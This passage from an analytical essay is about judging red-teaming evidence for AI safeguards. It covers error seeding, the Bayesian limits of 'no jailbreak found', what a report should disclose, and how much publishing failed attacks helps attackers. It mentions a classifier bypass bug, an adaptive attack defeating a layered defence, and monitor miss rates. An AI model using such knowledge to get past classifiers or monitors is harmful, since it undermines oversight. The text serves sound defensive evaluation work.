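The cost of an attack deters an attacker only if it exceeds what they can gain. A cost of $172,000 would deter a criminal who expects to make $50,000, but not a state with an operation worth $10 million. FAR.AI warns that its dollar figures are not market prices, because they assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. Its bound of $14,200 for Fable 5 is below the maximum reward Anthropic offered in 2025, so it does not show that searching for a jailbreak would cost more than the reward.

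### Planting flaws to test the testers

A defender can measure how good its testers are by planting a known number of flaws in a copy of the system, without telling the testers which flaws are planted, and counting how many they report. Software engineers call this error seeding, and Harlan Mills of IBM proposed it in the early 1970s.

Suppose the testers find eight of ten planted flaws and no real one. Before the test, the defender thought there was a 50% chance that the system contained one real flaw. If a real flaw is as easy to find as a planted one, the testers had a 20% chance of missing it, so the likelihood ratio is 0.2. The odds of a real flaw fall from 1 to 0.2, and the chance falls from 50% to about 17%.

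Ten planted flaws give only a rough estimate of the testers' ability. Finding eight of ten is compatible with a true detection rate from about 49% to 94%. At those limits, the chance that a real flaw remains after the test would be 34% and 5%, respectively. Planting 100 flaws and finding 80 would narrow the range considerably, but the defender would have to invent 100 different flaws.

If the testers find real flaws, the same method can estimate how many are left. Testers who find 80% of the planted flaws have probably found about 80% of the real ones too. If they found four real flaws, that suggests there are five in total, with one still hidden.

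For AI safeguards, a developer could train a test copy of a classifier without any examples of one forbidden topic or one known style of disguise, then see whether testers notice the gap. Customers should not have access to this copy, since a planted flaw is a real weakness. Anthropic's first bounty contained a similar flaw by accident, the software error that let some text through after the classifier had flagged it. At least one participant benefited from that error, which makes the failed attacks a little more convincing.

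The method's weakness is its assumption that real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones. The defender can plant only the flaws it thinks of, and the testers usually know the same papers and tricks, so a real attacker may use a method that neither knows. For example, standard attacks failed against McKenzie and colleagues' copy of a layered defence, but an attack designed for the layers succeeded. If a developer had planted ten weaknesses to standard attacks, its testers could have found them all without revealing anything about the flaw that the successful attack exploited.

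The result in the example above changes a great deal if the defender allows for this. Suppose a real flaw is equally likely to be a familiar kind, which the testers find 80% of the time, or an unfamiliar kind, which they find 5% of the time. They would then miss a real flaw 57.5% of the time, and finding nothing would lower the chance of a flaw only from 50% to 37%. If there is a flaw, the chance that it is the unfamiliar kind rises from 50% to 83%. If the same people kept testing, they would mostly be searching for flaws that the first round had already made unlikely.

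One remedy is to have a separate group plant the flaws. An outside team that has developed an unpublished attack could make a copy of the system vulnerable to it, and the developer's usual testers could then look for the weakness. Their success rate would probably be much lower than 80%, and closer to their real chance of finding a flaw that an inventive attacker would exploit.

Developers can use the same idea to check their monitoring and graders. A company could plant 100 harmful conversations in its traffic and count how many its monitor flags. FAR.AI checked its grader in a similar way, but used real answers that people had labelled afterwards. Planted conversations test whether the defender would notice a successful attack and label it correctly, but not whether an opponent would use that attack, so a defender also needs bounties.

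### What a report of failed attacks should state

A sentence such as "no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours" leaves out most of what a reader needs to judge the evidence. The missing information would usually fit on a page or two.

| What to state | What the reader can judge from it |
|---|---|
| Testers: how many, how they were chosen, and their past successes | Whether people who could break similar systems took part |
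| Access: the exact model and safeguards, what testers knew, and what feedback they got | Whether real attackers would have had less help or more |
| Effort: hours per person, attempts, computing cost and earlier development | Whether anyone worked long enough to find an attack that takes weeks |
| Rewards: the amount, who could claim it, and the conditions | Which holders of a working attack had reason to reveal it |
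| Variety: the number of distinct methods, and which were adaptive | How many independent failures the attempts represent |
| Success criteria: the rule, the date on which it was set, and the near misses | Whether a slightly different rule would have changed the result |
| Detection limits: error rates of graders and monitors, and how anyone measured them | How many successes the record may have missed |
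| Changes since the test: new models, safeguards and policies | Whether the result still applies |

The testers' past successes matter more than their number. Alongside its November 2026 contest, Gray Swan lists 4,508 testers, who made 5.7 million attempts. Only 1,179 of them (26%) ever broke a model, and together they did so 157,308 times. A developer that recruited five of the testers at random would have a 22% chance of getting nobody who had ever broken a model. Its report would list five people and their hours, just as it would for five experts.

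A record of failed attacks should include near misses, because an attack counts as a universal jailbreak only if it reaches a set threshold. In a test like FAR.AI's, a model would have withstood the test whether the best attack worked on 70% of the requests or 2%. If the developer published the best failed attack's score, readers could tell these results apart.

The developer should fix the success criteria before the test begins. If it sets them afterwards, it can find sensible-sounding reasons to exclude an unwelcome result, and readers can't tell whether it would have excluded a welcome one for the same reasons. The developer should also say which excluded reports would have counted under another reasonable rule, as Anthropic did in 2025 when it described the borderline case in its public demonstration.

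Timm and colleagues provide most of the information in the table, including the number of core strategies, the grader's error rates and the kinds of attack they left out. Without these details, the report would have looked more reassuring, but readers could not have calculated, for instance, that the biology result is weaker than the cyber result.

### What publication tells attackers

Developers have a legitimate reason to publish less than this, because attackers can also learn from failed attacks. Suppose an attacker has 20 possible methods, one of which works, and each takes five hours to try. Trying them in random order takes 52.5 hours on average. If the developer publishes the names of 15 of the methods that failed, the attacker has five left to try, and the average falls to 15 hours.

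A ranking of several models has another drawback, since it shows attackers which one to choose. FAR.AI expects people whom one model refuses to try others, so it thinks the protection of the public depends largely on the weakest leading model. Attackers could use FAR.AI's own table to find that model without trying the others. However, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* says anyone could find the building blocks of some successful attacks with about fifteen minutes of searching. Companies that buy these models and governments that regulate them had no comparable source of information.

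FAR.AI compromised by publishing its results and withholding its methods. It showed the full report to the developers before publication so they could correct errors and fix weaknesses. It offers the same version on request to government bodies, AI safety institutes, other leading developers and established security researchers. It left some attacks out of the public material entirely. Most readers therefore cannot check whether the hidden methods were as varied as FAR.AI says, but several of the organisations with access have the skill to check, and the developers of Grok and Gemini have an obvious motive to point out mistakes.

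Much of the information in the table, such as the number of testers, their hours, the rewards and the success criteria, would hardly help an attacker break a system. Developers could also report that 23 distinct strategies failed without naming them. Detection limits are the hardest to publish, because an attacker who learns that a monitor misses nine attacks in ten has less reason to wait. A developer could give the miss rate to a government tester and publish only the tester's judgement of whether the monitoring is good enough to support the claim.
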